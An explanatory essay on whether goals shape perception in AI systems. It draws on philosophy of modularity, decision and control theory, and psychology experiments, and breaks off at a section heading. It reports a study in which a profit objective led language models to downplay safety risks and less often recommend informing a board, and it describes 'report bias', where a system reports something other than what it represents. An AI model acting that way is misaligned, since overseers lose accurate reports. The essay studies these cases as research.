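# Do an AI system's goals shape what it perceives?

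## What does it mean for goals to shape perception?

Cognitive penetration is a supposed influence of beliefs, wants and moods on perception itself. A hungry person might see food in a blurred picture, or an underconfident performer might see displeasure in neutral faces. Psychologists have argued about it since the late 1940s, when Jerome Bruner and the New Look movement held that needs and values alter what people see, down to the lowest levels of vision. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the best-known case for the opposing view in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), arguing that perceptual systems work without access to much of what a person believes or wants.

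The same question arises for artificial systems that learn. As developers train a system towards a goal, it acquires internal states that carry information about its surroundings. Those states might represent the world in a way that would serve other goals just as well. They might instead leave out whatever the goal did not require, or distort the world towards what earns reward. The phrase "goals shape perception" covers all of these outcomes, although they have different consequences and call for different evidence.

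### A robot that looks for gold

Suppose a robot works along a stream bed. It has a camera, an arm and a neural network that turns images into movements. Its developers trained it by giving it a point for every piece of gold it found. The stream also holds grey pebbles and scraps of brass, which is yellow and shiny like gold. The points could affect the robot's response to brass in four ways.

In *directed sensing*, a system's goals influence where it points its sensors. The robot may aim its camera at the inside of bends, where heavy metal settles, and so never film the brass that lies elsewhere. Jenkin and Siegel (2015), in *Cognitive Penetrability*, give a human example of this influence, which they call humdrum. A berry picker who likes fat blueberries searches for them and is less likely to overlook them.

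Or the robot may film everything but keep only the distinction between gold and not-gold, so that brass and grey pebbles produce the same internal state. This is *selection*: the goal determines which features of the world the system encodes, or how finely. The encoding is still accurate, since brass is not gold, but it becomes a problem when somebody asks the robot for brass, because its network no longer distinguishes brass from pebbles. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Use and usability* about a rat in a maze: the texture of the walls is useless to the rat until it needs a place to climb out.

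In *distortion*, a goal makes the system's representation err in a systematic direction, for instance towards what the system seeks. A robot that earns points for gold might aim its camera at a scrap of brass and get a sharp image, yet its network goes into the state that gold normally produces. The mistake alone does not establish distortion, since a cheap camera also confuses the two metals. If the goal is responsible, a robot that earned its points for brass should not make the same mistake.

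Lastly, the robot may represent the brass correctly and report gold anyway, perhaps because its points depended on its reports and nobody tested the metal. In this case, called *report bias*, the goal changes what the system says or chooses but not how it represents the object. Jenkin and Siegel's berry picker can likewise see accurately that the berries are green and tiny and still conclude that they are ready for a pie.

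The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception and Epistemic Justification* includes a story by the philosopher Peter Markie, adapted here, about two prospectors who look at the same nugget. It looks like gold to both of them, to the expert because of long practice and to the novice because he badly wants to find gold. Their experiences match and only the causes differ, so comparing the experiences can't reveal the effect of desire. To identify that effect, we would need to know how the nugget would have looked to the novice without the desire.

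Of the ways goals might shape perception, only distortion is dramatic, because looking again does not correct it. In *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, Siegel (2011) imagines Jill, who believes that Jack is angry, sees anger in his face because of that belief, and then treats his face as fresh evidence. Jill thinks she is testing her belief against the world, but the anger she sees comes from the belief itself. Directed sensing usually leaves a way out, since a robot can turn its camera and record what it missed, but Siegel points out that a person who could attend only to angry faces would be as badly cut off from the evidence as one who saw anger everywhere. Jenkin and Siegel add that effects on gaze do not threaten Fodor's view that the visual system is sealed off, since even a sealed-off system gives different outputs when it receives different inputs.

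Studies often conflate these cases. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight language models documents with ambiguous safety signals from a fictional manufacturer. In some trials, the instructions also said that the model's primary objective was to maximise the firm's profitability. In those trials, the models rated the same risks as less severe, and the share of answers that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 percent. The paper concludes that the profit objective changes what the models "perceive", not merely what they report, because nothing else in the trial changed. But a severity rating is itself an output, which the model produces after reading the objective. Over 99 percent of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk, with or without the objective. A change in judgement or reporting would explain these results at least as well as a change in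 anything like perception.

### Modules, encapsulation and cognitive penetration

A module, in Fodor's sense, is a mental system that does one kind of job largely on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists Fodor's nine marks of a module. A module handles a narrow range of subjects, runs automatically, works fast, uses a limited store of information, and has intermediate steps that the rest of the mind can't access. It produces fairly simple outputs, occupies a fixed place in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops on a characteristic schedule. A system needs most of these marks, to an appreciable degree, to count as a module.

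The restricted store of information is the mark that matters here. A process is *encapsulated* when it cannot draw on information from elsewhere in the system, such as beliefs or goals. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the standard example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor treated encapsulation as more or less essential to a module. In *Perceptual Integration, Modularity, and Cognitive Penetration*, Burnston and Cohen quote a later passage in which he placed it "at the heart of modularity", though they themselves think that information sources interact at every level of perception. The other eight marks would not settle the question about the robot, because a fast, narrow, automatic classifier of lumps could still take the current goal as an input. If the classifier is encapsulated, no instruction to the robot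 can make it register brass as gold.

*Cognitive penetration* is a change in the content of perception caused by a belief, desire or intention, with the input and the direction of attention held fixed. Siegel first tries a definition without the condition on attention, but it includes the moth expert, who sees moths on bark where a novice sees none only because her eyes settle on the right spots. She therefore adds that both observers must attend to the same things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that excluding the effects of attention is more controversial than excluding those of head movements. Siegel also notes that an opponent can reply to any alleged case that the person may be wrong about her own experience, may have formed a belief after an accurate experience, or may have noticed something that was there all along.

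Pylyshyn (1999) adds a requirement in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*. A system is cognitively penetrable if the function it computes is sensitive to goals and beliefs "in a semantically coherent way", meaning that the change bears some logical relation to what the organism knows or wants. Turning up the contrast on the robot's camera would alter its classifications, but the change would have nothing to do with gold. Pylyshyn's own claim covers only early vision, the stage that computes properties such as shape and surface layout. He allows cognition to act before that stage, by directing attention, and after it, when a person identifies what is there. This complicates the gold example, because deciding that a yellow lump *is gold* looks like identification. On his account, a craving for gold could freely affect that decision, and early vision would count as penetrated only if the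 surface properties it computes for the lump also changed.

Encapsulation is also a stronger property than freedom from penetration. Hearing speech may draw on the sight of moving lips, and so not be encapsulated, yet still be closed to beliefs and wants. Likewise, the robot's lump classifier could use a weight sensor in the arm and still be closed to the robot's goal.

### What stands for perception and for a goal in a machine

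A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its *activations*, from the numbers it receives. In the robot, the first layers process something close to raw pixels, the last layers set the motors, and activations in between depend on what kind of lump is in front of the camera. A system's *world representation* is the part of its internal state that carries information about the world outside it. It is the closest thing a network has to perception.

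However, carrying information is a weak condition. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with people who see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responded identically to faces and outlets, its activity would carry perfectly reliable information that a face *or* an outlet is present, and neither response would count as an error. By the same reasoning, the robot's confused state accurately represents "gold or brass", so by definition it isn't distorted. To call a state wrong, we have to say what it is for, which Baker and colleagues do by assuming a task, such as identifying other humans.

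That remedy is awkward for the robot, since the goal under investigation would help decide what counts as a mistake. It is better to find a second use of the same state. Suppose the state also controls how hard the arm lifts. Gold is more than twice as dense as brass, so if the arm lifts a scrap of brass much too hard, it has treated the brass as gold in a task where gold earns nothing extra. In *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*, Harding similarly requires that a system use the information in its activations and that the activations be able to misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the second criterion because representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. A study of distortion needs that criterion, though a general theory of representation may not.

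A goal has several possible counterparts. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, a *reward* is a number that the system receives after it acts. The *value* of a state or an action is the total future reward expected from it, with later reward discounted. For a state s this is

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁ is the reward on the next step, E stands for the expected amount, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a nugget worth one point that the robot will certainly reach on the third step contributes 0.81 to the value of its present position. Value depends on the state of the world and on the way the robot will go on to behave. Many systems compute an estimate of it inside the same network that processes the images, so a single activation may carry information about the lump and about the points it promises.

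A robot may never receive another reward after training ends. It still has a *learned preference*, a tendency of the trained network to bring about some outcomes over others, which need not match the reward. If every yellow object in the training stream was gold, the robot may have learned to collect yellow objects. It would then pick up brass while representing brass correctly, and an observer who assumed it was after gold would wrongly conclude that its perception was distorted. After training, language models, and vision-language models that take in pictures as well as text, can also be given a goal for one occasion through a *prompt instruction*, a sentence such as "find the gold".

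None of this assumes conscious experience. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not we would say it has a mind. The thermostat's goal doesn't affect what it represents, since turning the dial to 75 doesn't itself change the thermometer reading.

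Definitions from the human debate don't fully carry over to machines. Siegel defines penetration as a change in visual experience, which for her is a conscious state whose content is how things look to the subject. That picks out one of the many states between eye and action. A network has dozens of layers, and there is no fact about how things look to it that could settle which of them is perception. If brass and gold are distinct in one layer and merged ten layers later, whether the later layer counts as perception or judgment is partly a matter of stipulation. Pylyshyn's definition carries over more easily because it concerns the function that a process computes, but someone still has to decide where the process begins and ends. A usable claim about a machine therefore has to specify which layer and which fact it concerns.

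The human debate also relies on the difference between how a thing looks and what the viewer believes about it. People can report this difference, and machines can produce the same words. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, showed two vision-language models new drawings of 25 illusions. The models seldom gave the illusory answer when asked for the physical facts, but often gave it when asked how the picture looked, even after the prompt had stated the truth. This resembles the human pattern with the Müller-Lyer lines, but Watanabe grants that the models may just have learned how people describe such figures, and that the data are not enough to tell whether this is the explanation.

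### Probes and steering

Researchers therefore also look inside the network, using a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from the network's activations. For the robot, they would record the activations h at one layer while the camera films thousands of lumps, label each recording "gold" or "brass", and fit a rule ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are learned and g turns the result into a prediction. If the rule works on new lumps, the layer contains the information. If the probe predicts "brass" while the robot reports gold, the likely diagnosis is report bias. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the method's limits in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise, so they recommend a simple probe and a control with random labels. The gap between the two scores indicates how much of the success comes from the representation. A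 low score may mean only that the probe was too weak, so selection is hard to prove this way. A high score does not show that the network uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing.

*Steering* tests whether a system uses a direction in its activations, by adding that direction and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Researchers commonly get a direction v by subtracting the average activation for one kind of case from the average for another, here brass from gold. They then replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the robot now reaches for a scrap of brass that it would have ignored, the direction causally influences its behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found in one setting may fail in another, and that a single push can disturb several features at once. This warning applies to the robot because gold was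 always worth having in its training, so v may stand for "gold", for "worth picking up", or for a mixture, and the arm would move in each case.

### Influence in training and influence at run time

A goal can affect a network's representations during training or at run time. *Training-time influence* is slow, as reward adjusts the network's weights over many trials. *Run-time influence* is immediate and occurs when someone gives a goal to a finished system whose weights no longer change. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) gives a small example of run-time influence. A vision-language model produced one fixed sentence about a photograph while its instructions told it either to imagine some other object or not to think about that object. Both instructions named the object, yet in the later layers examined, the activations were closer to the object's concept under "imagine" for 95 to 99 percent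 of concepts. So an instruction can change what is active in a network while it processes a picture. This does not establish that the model represents the photograph wrongly, because it could represent the imagined object and still represent the photograph accurately.

Philosophers draw a parallel distinction between synchronic penetration, which takes effect quickly, and diachronic penetration, the slow kind discussed in *Diachronic Penetrability* (2013). Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, varies between cultures, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of modules can accept this, since the visual environment of childhood may shape a system that beliefs cannot influence afterwards. The gold robot could be similar. Years of reward may have produced a classifier that only sorts things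 into gold and not-gold, and instructions may have no effect on the finished classifier, even an instruction to look for brass. The robot's goal would then have thoroughly shaped its perception during training but would not affect it at run time.

### Reading a system's beliefs and changing its goals

The distinction matters in practice partly because people would like to find out what an AI system takes to be true. Chalmers argues that safety work requires knowing both a system's model of the world and its goals, because a system that represents that an earthquake has happened is very different from one that aims to cause an earthquake. If the robot has only report bias, an operator learns more from its activations than from its reports. If its perception is distorted, the activations are misleading too, and the operator has to inspect the lump.

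The other is to change a system's goal and keep its knowledge. If the gold robot's world representation already separates gold from brass, an owner who wants it to collect brass can easily succeed by changing only its preference. After selection, the robot has either discarded that distinction or never stored it, so the owner must teach it. After distortion, the outcome depends on how quickly the goal influences the representation. An error that the current goal produces at run time may disappear with that goal, but one that training wrote into the weights may persist, and the robot would still mistake brass for gold after it stopped seeking gold.

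## Why would a system keep its goals out of its picture of the world?

Psychologists, decision theorists and control engineers have each given reasons why a system does better if it works out how things are, without regard to what it wants, before deciding what to do. This separation would also let us change the system's goal and keep its knowledge, but that convenience doesn't explain why evolution or training would produce such a system.

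### Fodor and Pylyshyn on sealed-off vision

Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compares perception with the blink reflex. If a trusted friend jabs a finger close to your eye, you will blink however sure you are that the friend would never hurt you, because the reflex has no access to that belief. Fodor thought perception is like a reflex in this way, but like thinking in that it involves inference. The light that reaches the eye fits many different scenes, so the visual system has to infer which one is present, using premises that the light does not supply. Fodor accused Bruner's school of concluding from this that everything a person believes or wants can serve as a premise, which does not follow, because a system can use some background information without having access to all of it. Vision might rely on stored rules about how solid shapes project onto the retina and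 still have no access to what the person knows about the price of gold.

Fodor's shortest argument for such a restriction is that the Müller-Lyer illusion persists even for someone who very much wants it to go away. The remark about wanting bears directly on goals, though he gives it only one sentence. He then explains why animals would have evolved this way: "Prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals." An antelope that saw a lion as a rock because it wanted to keep grazing would soon be killed.

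Speed is another possible reason. An animal has to identify what is nearby in time to eat it or escape it, and searching all its beliefs would take too long. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who see a rapid series of pictures can match one to a description with 70 percent accuracy when each picture lasts 125 milliseconds, and with 96 percent accuracy at 167 milliseconds. The argument from speed works better for beliefs than for goals. A person has a huge number of beliefs, but "find gold" is a short instruction that a visual system could consult without much delay.

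Fodor's perceptual systems are also sensitive to stakes. He calls them "extremely nervous" and expects them to accept false alarms, since an animal that flees from a shadow loses less than one that overlooks a predator. A module could therefore have a permanent bias that reflects what mattered to the animal's ancestors, but it could not adjust that bias to suit what the animal wants now. The equivalent in an AI system would be goals that shape perception during training but not at run time.

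Pylyshyn adds that vision follows its own rules, which often look unreasonable. When one shape covers part of another, people see a complete shape that continues behind the cover. He reproduces a drawing by the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa in which the sensible guess for the hidden shape is a plain octagon, like the examples on either side, but people see a complicated, lopsided figure. If vision could draw on general reasoning, people should see the octagon. He also points to patients who lose some visual abilities while their reasoning stays intact, and to others with the opposite pattern.

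An illusion shows only that a particular belief or wish failed to affect a particular process, and Fodor himself infers no more than that the share of our beliefs and desires that affects how we see is "at most, less than all of it". He also set three conditions for an experiment that would count against him. First, the information that influences perception has to come from outside the module's own store. Showing that people recognise words more easily than non-words would not meet this condition, because a language module would presumably contain a dictionary. Second, the effect has to be on perception, not on a later judgement or on the person's readiness to say yes. Psychologists try to separate these effects with signal detection theory. Third, the affected process must be the one normally used in perception, not a backup for blurred or noisy input. In 1985 he knew of very few experiments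 that met all three conditions.

### Probabilities first, payoffs second

Decision theory offers an argument that does not depend on biology. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes subjective expected utility, the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern and later of Savage, as the standard economic theory of decisions under uncertainty. A *utility* u(a,s) measures how good the outcome is if the system takes action a while the world is in state s. In the Bayesian version of the theory, the system starts with a *prior* p(s), its probability for each state before it looks. After an observation o it updates:

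p(s|o) = p(o|s)p(s) / Σₛ′ p(o|s′)p(s′).

Then it chooses the action a that maximises

Σₛ p(s|o)u(a,s).

Utility appears only in the second formula.

Suppose a tenth of the yellow lumps in the robot's stream are gold and the rest are brass. The camera registers a deep shine from 90 percent of gold lumps and 30 percent of brass ones. A lump with the shine is then gold with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. If the robot earns 12 points for taking gold, loses 1 for taking brass and gets nothing for leaving the lump, then taking it is worth 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 1 = 2.25 points on average, so the robot should take it. If gold earned only 2 points, the probability would still be 0.25, but taking the lump would be worth −0.25 points on average, so the robot should leave it.

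Suppose the robot's desire for gold pushes the probability up to 0.5. When gold earns 12 points, the robot takes the lump, as it would have anyway. When gold earns 2 points, the robot calculates 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, takes the lump, and loses an average of a quarter of a point each time. The calculation already counts what gold is worth, and the inflated probability counts it again. The undistorted 0.25 would also be useful to an owner who wants brass, since it means the probability of brass is 0.75.

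All this describes an ideal calculator, which can hold a probability for every state and compare every action. It gives a reason to build a system in two steps, but it doesn't show that any brain or network works that way.

### The separation principle in control theory

Engineers have proved a related result for machines that act again and again on noisy measurements, as an autopilot does. The lecture slides *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (Stanford, 2009) set out the standard case. The state xₜ, for instance a vehicle's position and speed, changes according to

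xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Baₜ + wₜ, with measurements yₜ = Cxₜ + vₜ.

Here aₜ is the action and wₜ and vₜ are random noise. The matrices A, B and C describe how the state evolves, how actions move it and what the sensors pick up. The controller's goal is to keep the expected total of xₜᵀQxₜ + aₜᵀRaₜ as low as possible, where Q sets the penalty for being off target and R the penalty for effort. The best policy is

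aₜ = Kₜx̂ₜ, where x̂ₜ = E(xₜ | y₀, …, yₜ).

A procedure called the Kalman filter computes the estimate x̂ₜ, which is the average state given all the measurements so far. The numbers Kₜ, which turn the estimate into an action, depend on Q and R, but the weights the filter gives to new measurements do not. This is the *separation principle*, which lets the designer build the estimator while "ignoring the control problem" and then lets the controller treat the estimate as if it were the true state.

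For example, suppose the robot predicts that it is 10 metres along the stream, with an error variance of 4. Its position sensor, which has an error variance of 1, reads 15 metres. The filter gives the new reading a weight of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and moves the estimate to 14 metres. A harsher penalty for missing the target would make the robot drive harder, but the estimate would still be 14 metres.

The standard proof of the separation principle requires linear equations, a quadratic cost and independent Gaussian noise. Derpich and Yüksel (2022) note in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* that in discrete time separation also holds for other kinds of noise, although the estimate is then no longer a linear function of the measurements. Proving separation takes more care in continuous time. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) write in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control,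 Redux* that early writers often just assumed that the choice of control does not affect the size of the estimation error, when they needed to prove it.

That assumption fails when actions have a *dual effect*, meaning that they change both the world and how much the system will know about it. A robot that turns a lump over moves it and exposes its other side. In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse argued that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, acting on the best estimate as if it were certain is optimal exactly when there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel found a counterexample, a system in which this policy is optimal even though the actions have a dual effect.

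Outside these conditions, a single best estimate may not be enough. A robot near a drop should move differently when its position is uncertain by five metres rather than one, so the controller needs the full probability distribution. The goal may also determine which measurements are worth making. But once a measurement arrives, the system still interprets it using Bayes' rule, which has no term for utility. So where the separation principle fails, a system has good reason to let its goals guide what it measures, but not to let them distort how it interprets the results.

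### When the system cannot keep everything

The case for leaving goals out of the world representation weakens once storage or processing is limited. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review an economic theory, founded by Christopher Sims in 2003, about agents who cannot process all the information available to them but can choose what to attend to. The agent chooses how its actions will depend on the state so as to maximise

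E[u(a,s)] − λI(a;s),

where I(a;s), the *mutual information*, measures how much the action reveals about the state, and λ is the price of information. Utility now affects what the agent learns. A manager who sets prices might follow weak demand closely and strong demand only roughly, and would then make her larger pricing mistakes when demand is strong.

*Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) points out that this problem is equivalent to one in rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory about how well a signal can survive compression. Negative utility replaces the usual measure of error. ("Distortion" here means any loss from compression, not an error towards what the system wants.) The less information the agent can process, the more abstract its best actions become, meaning that it uses one action that does reasonably well across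 many states.

A small example shows how the stakes determine what is worth keeping. A robot handles lumps of metal that are either gold or brass and either loose or stuck, with all four combinations equally likely. It films each lump, stores one bit, and then has to choose a bin for the metal and a tool to lift it with. One bit can only sort the four combinations into two groups. The table gives the average points per lump for different ways of using the bit.

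| What the bit records | Right bin earns 10, right tool earns 2 | Right bin earns 2, right tool earns 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold or brass | 11 | 7 |
| Loose or stuck | 7 | 11 |
| Loose gold or anything else | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

With the first set of stakes, the robot should record the metal. It then always picks the right bin, which earns 10 points, and guesses the right tool half the time, which adds 1 point on average. If the stakes change after training and the robot cannot learn a new code, it earns an average of 7 points per lump, while a robot trained for the new stakes would earn 11.

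Yet the robot's representation contains no error. When the bit means "gold", loose gold and stuck gold are equally likely, and the robot can assign each a probability of one half. Maćkowiak and colleagues build this accuracy into the theory by requiring that the agent's beliefs, averaged over everything it might observe, equal its prior. In the example, the average is one quarter for each state. A robot that overestimated the chance of gold on average would break this constraint. Rational inattention therefore produces selection but rules out distortion by assumption.

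It does allow a lean in behaviour. When mutual information sets the cost, the agent's probability of taking action a in state s is

P(a|s) = p(a)e^(u(a,s)/λ) / Σ_b p(b)e^(u(b,s)/λ),

where p(a) is how often it takes that action overall. Actions that looked good in advance get a bonus in every state. An observer might watch a robot pick up too many lumps and suspect that it sees gold everywhere, when it is only saving effort on inspection.

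The location of the capacity limit also matters, because a limit predicts selection in the agent's representation of the world only if it comes before or inside that representation. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) at first treats the agent's estimate of its environment as exact and puts the limit between that estimate and the action. Such an agent could represent the world in detail and use only a little of that detail.

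### Why choices do not reveal the division

An observer may be unable to tell a system's beliefs and goals apart, even if the system follows decision theory perfectly. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces this difficulty to work by Block and Marschak in 1960, which showed that ordinary data about choices mix up what people want with what they perceive. Expected utility depends on probabilities and utilities only through their products, p(s)u(a,s), so an observer can multiply all the utilities in one state by a positive number, divide that state's probability by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one without changing how the actions rank.

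Two robots face the same shiny lump. Each can take it, leave it and score no points, or accept a small penalty to weigh it first and keep it only if it is gold.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the lump is gold | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Payoff for taking it, if gold / if brass | 12 / −1 | 4 / −1 |
| Payoff for weighing it first, if gold / if brass | 11.4 / −0.6 | 3.8 / −0.6 |
| Expected payoff for taking it | 2.25 | 1.5 |
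| Expected payoff for weighing it first | 2.4 | 1.6 |

From outside, a distorted picture of the world can look the same as a strong preference. Suppose robot A estimates the chance of gold accurately and values gold highly, while robot B overestimates the chance and values gold less. Both weigh the lump first, and they would agree about any further option whose payoffs differed between the two robots in the same way. New evidence wouldn't make them behave differently either, because it multiplies both robots' odds of gold by the same factor.

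To get a unique answer, the observer has to assume that some prize is worth the same to the robot in every state. The observer can then offer a choice between three tokens if the lump is gold and one token if it is brass. If the robot is indifferent, it must think brass is three times as likely as gold, which gives a probability of 0.25 for gold. The robot's choices cannot confirm the assumption. A token might be worth less to a robot that has just found gold, just as a small win means less to someone who is already rich, and in that case robot B's description could be the true one. The observer could instead assume that the robot's beliefs match the known frequency of gold, but that would assume there is no distortion, which is the question under investigation. Knowing the reward from training doesn't settle the matter, because the robot's learned preference may differ from it.

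The two-step recipe is therefore a claim about a system's internal organisation. Good decisions are weak evidence for it, because a network could store the products of probability and utility without ever computing either one separately. Similarly, researchers in reinforcement learning call two models of the world *value equivalent* if they give the same value calculations for a chosen set of policies and value functions, even if the models differ in other ways.

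### Knowledge can improve perception, but can desire?

Some theorists reject the idea that perception is sealed off. The psychologist Gary Lupyan agrees with Fodor that sensory input is ambiguous but draws the opposite conclusion. He relies on *predictive processing*, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions fail. On this view, knowledge that would reduce the overall error should influence even the early stages of perception. Observation guided by a good theory would then be more accurate than observation without one.

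Pylyshyn's history of computer vision describes how engineers in the 1960s and 1970s wrote programs that marked an edge wherever the brightness of an image changed by more than some threshold. With a low threshold the programs marked shadows and noise, and with a high one they missed edges that any person could see. One remedy was to vary the threshold according to where knowledge of the scene made an edge likely. Pylyshyn accepted in 1999 that virtually all successful vision systems of the time used stored models of objects, but argued that a visual system can have useful assumptions about the world built into it and still be unaffected by what its owner currently believes.

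Clarke (2020), in *Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation*, suggests that both camps may have overstated the conflict. Perception could be a chain of modules in which a belief alters the output of one module before the next receives it, perhaps through mental imagery. Each module would still use only its own store of information, so encapsulation could hold for the individual modules. But the chain as a whole could still make the robot see brass as gold.

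Lupyan's argument supports the influence of knowledge on perception much more readily than that of desire. If the robot learns that a stretch of the stream is rich in gold, it should raise its prior p(s), and a doubtful yellow lump should then look more like gold. Wanting gold is no evidence that gold is there, so letting the desire raise the prior would normally increase the robot's error. Some models describe perception as maximising a utility, but *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* explains that this utility is usually a log-likelihood, which measures how well a hypothesis fits the observation and doesn't depend on what the perceiver wants to be true.

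Goals have a legitimate place in Lupyan's account, because a representation that suits one task may be poor for another, and attention adjusts it, which amounts to selection. *Noise, uncertainty, and interest* (2017) questions how much predictive processing explains, arguing that a claim some of its supporters make about penetration fails to account for many of the possible cases that philosophers care about.

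### What would make distortion pay

Theory thus predicts that a system with limited capacity will blur or drop what its goal does not require, but it gives no general reason to expect a system whose goal is to collect gold to represent brass as gold. One possible cause of such distortion is a later stage that cannot take the stakes into account. Suppose the robot's arm has a fixed trigger and grabs a lump only when the classifier puts the probability of gold above 0.5. With gold worth 12 points, the robot should grab a shiny lump that has a 0.25 probability of being gold, but the trigger doesn't fire. If training can adjust the classifier but not the trigger, it will compensate for this fault in the arm by pushing the classifier's output for shiny lumps above 0.5, and the robot will earn an extra 2.25 points per lump. Fodor's nervous perception may have a similar origin, if an animal's escape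 response is too quick to take into account what the animal loses by running away.

If this is the cause, giving the arm an adjustable trigger should remove the advantage of the error, and further training could then correct the error. The other possible cause is that holding the belief is itself beneficial. For example, expecting gold may make a cold day in the water easier for a prospector to bear. His desire could then distort what he sees without improving any of his decisions.

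## Do people see what they want to see?

Fodor expected natural selection to have eliminated wishful seeing, but many psychologists believe they have observed it in experiments. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of desires, beliefs, emotions and similar states on what people see. They argued that a few recurring flaws explain all of these reports. Only some of the papers concern desire, and some of the main experiments on it have held up much better than others.

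### Coins and need

Bruner and Goodman (1947), in *Value and Need as Organizing Factors in Perception*, asked 30 ten-year-olds to turn a knob to match the size of a circle of light to another object. Twenty of the children judged coins, from a penny to a half dollar, first from memory and then with the coin in the palm of one hand. The other ten judged grey cardboard discs of the same sizes. Half of the coin group came from a school for children from prosperous families and half from a settlement house in a Boston slum. The children made the light larger for coins than for discs, and the error grew with the value of the coin up to the quarter. Poor children overestimated the coins more than rich children did, and Bruner and Goodman took this as evidence that things look larger to people who need them.

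The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that this would be cognitive penetration only if the coins looked larger to the children, not if the children merely judged them larger because of their value. The children's estimates from memory make the result harder to interpret. Rich children overestimated the half dollar by 17.4 percent when they could see it and by 34.7 percent from memory, but poor children were more accurate from memory. Bruner and Goodman guessed that poverty had weakened the poor children's powers of fantasy.

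In 1949, Carter and Schooler repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 48 children, and found much smaller errors. McCurdy (1956) collected their figures in *Coin Perception Studies and the Concept of Schemata*. The figures are the average estimated diameters in millimetres with the object in view.

| Coin | True diameter | Estimate for the coin | Estimate for a similar grey disc |
|---|---|---|---|
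| Dime | 17.8 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| Penny | 19.0 | 18.1 | 18.0 |
| Nickel | 21.2 | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| Quarter | 24.1 | 25.6 | 24.4 |
| Half dollar | 30.5 | 33.5 | 31.9 |

The dime is worth more than a penny or a nickel, yet the children underestimated its size by more than that of either coin, which doesn't fit Bruner and Goodman's account. McCurdy proposed that people remember a rough scheme of the coins, which exaggerates the differences in size because that helps people tell the coins apart. A child looking at a familiar coin would rely partly on this scheme instead of examining the coin closely. McCurdy also noted that Bruner and Goodman never specified whether "size" meant diameter or area, so the children's average estimate for a quarter in view could be a diameter of 33.0 or 28.2 millimetres.

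Wealth is a poor way to vary need, as Bruner later conceded. An experiment by Lambert, Solomon and Watson instead gave an object value in the laboratory. Children aged three to five turned a crank to earn a poker chip, which they exchanged for candy. They judged the chip's size by adjusting a knob. After ten days they judged it to be larger than they had at the start, and the effect faded once they could no longer exchange the chip for candy. McCurdy suspected that excited small children turn the knob carelessly and too far, but he had little evidence for this. The experiment supports an effect of value better than the comparison of rich and poor does, though it still measures only how children set a knob.

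Later work suggests that memory and habit matter a great deal. *Coin Value and Perceived Size* (Smith, Fuller and Forrest, 1975) reports size estimates from 478 people in Ireland, some collected just after the country decimalised its currency and others two or three years later. People overestimated the size of all the familiar coins, but they underestimated a newly introduced coin at first and overestimated it only later. People could learn the new coin's value on the first day, so knowing its value was apparently not enough to make it seem bigger.

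Hasegawa (2020), in *The Size-Value Compatibility Effect*, ran two preregistered experiments, with 24 and 48 people, in which participants saw pictures of a 10-yen and a 100-yen coin and picked the larger picture. Participants had already handled the real coins, which are almost the same size. They took about 60 milliseconds longer when the 10-yen picture was larger than when the 100-yen picture was, and they made more errors (4.0 percent instead of 0.9 in the first experiment, and 2.6 instead of 1.0 in the second). This would happen if the 100-yen coin looked bigger than it was, but also if both coins looked their actual size and a tendency to pick the more valuable coin interfered with picking the larger one.

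*The Critical Trigger for Cognitive Penetration* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest modern counterpart to the 1947 task. In one experiment, 29 students adjusted a circle to match a picture of a US dollar coin or a one-yen coin that stayed on the screen, and the coin's value had no significant effect. In another, two coins of equal size disappeared before a word told participants whether to compare them by size or by value, and value influenced their judgements of size. Liao and colleagues conclude that cognition penetrates perception when the sensory input is weak. But the coins were no longer visible when participants learned which comparison to make, and they used the same two keys to answer "larger" and "more valuable", so a mix-up in memory or in choosing a key is a simpler explanation. Together, the coin experiments give little reason to think that value changes how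 big a coin looks while a person is looking at it.

### Pictures with two readings

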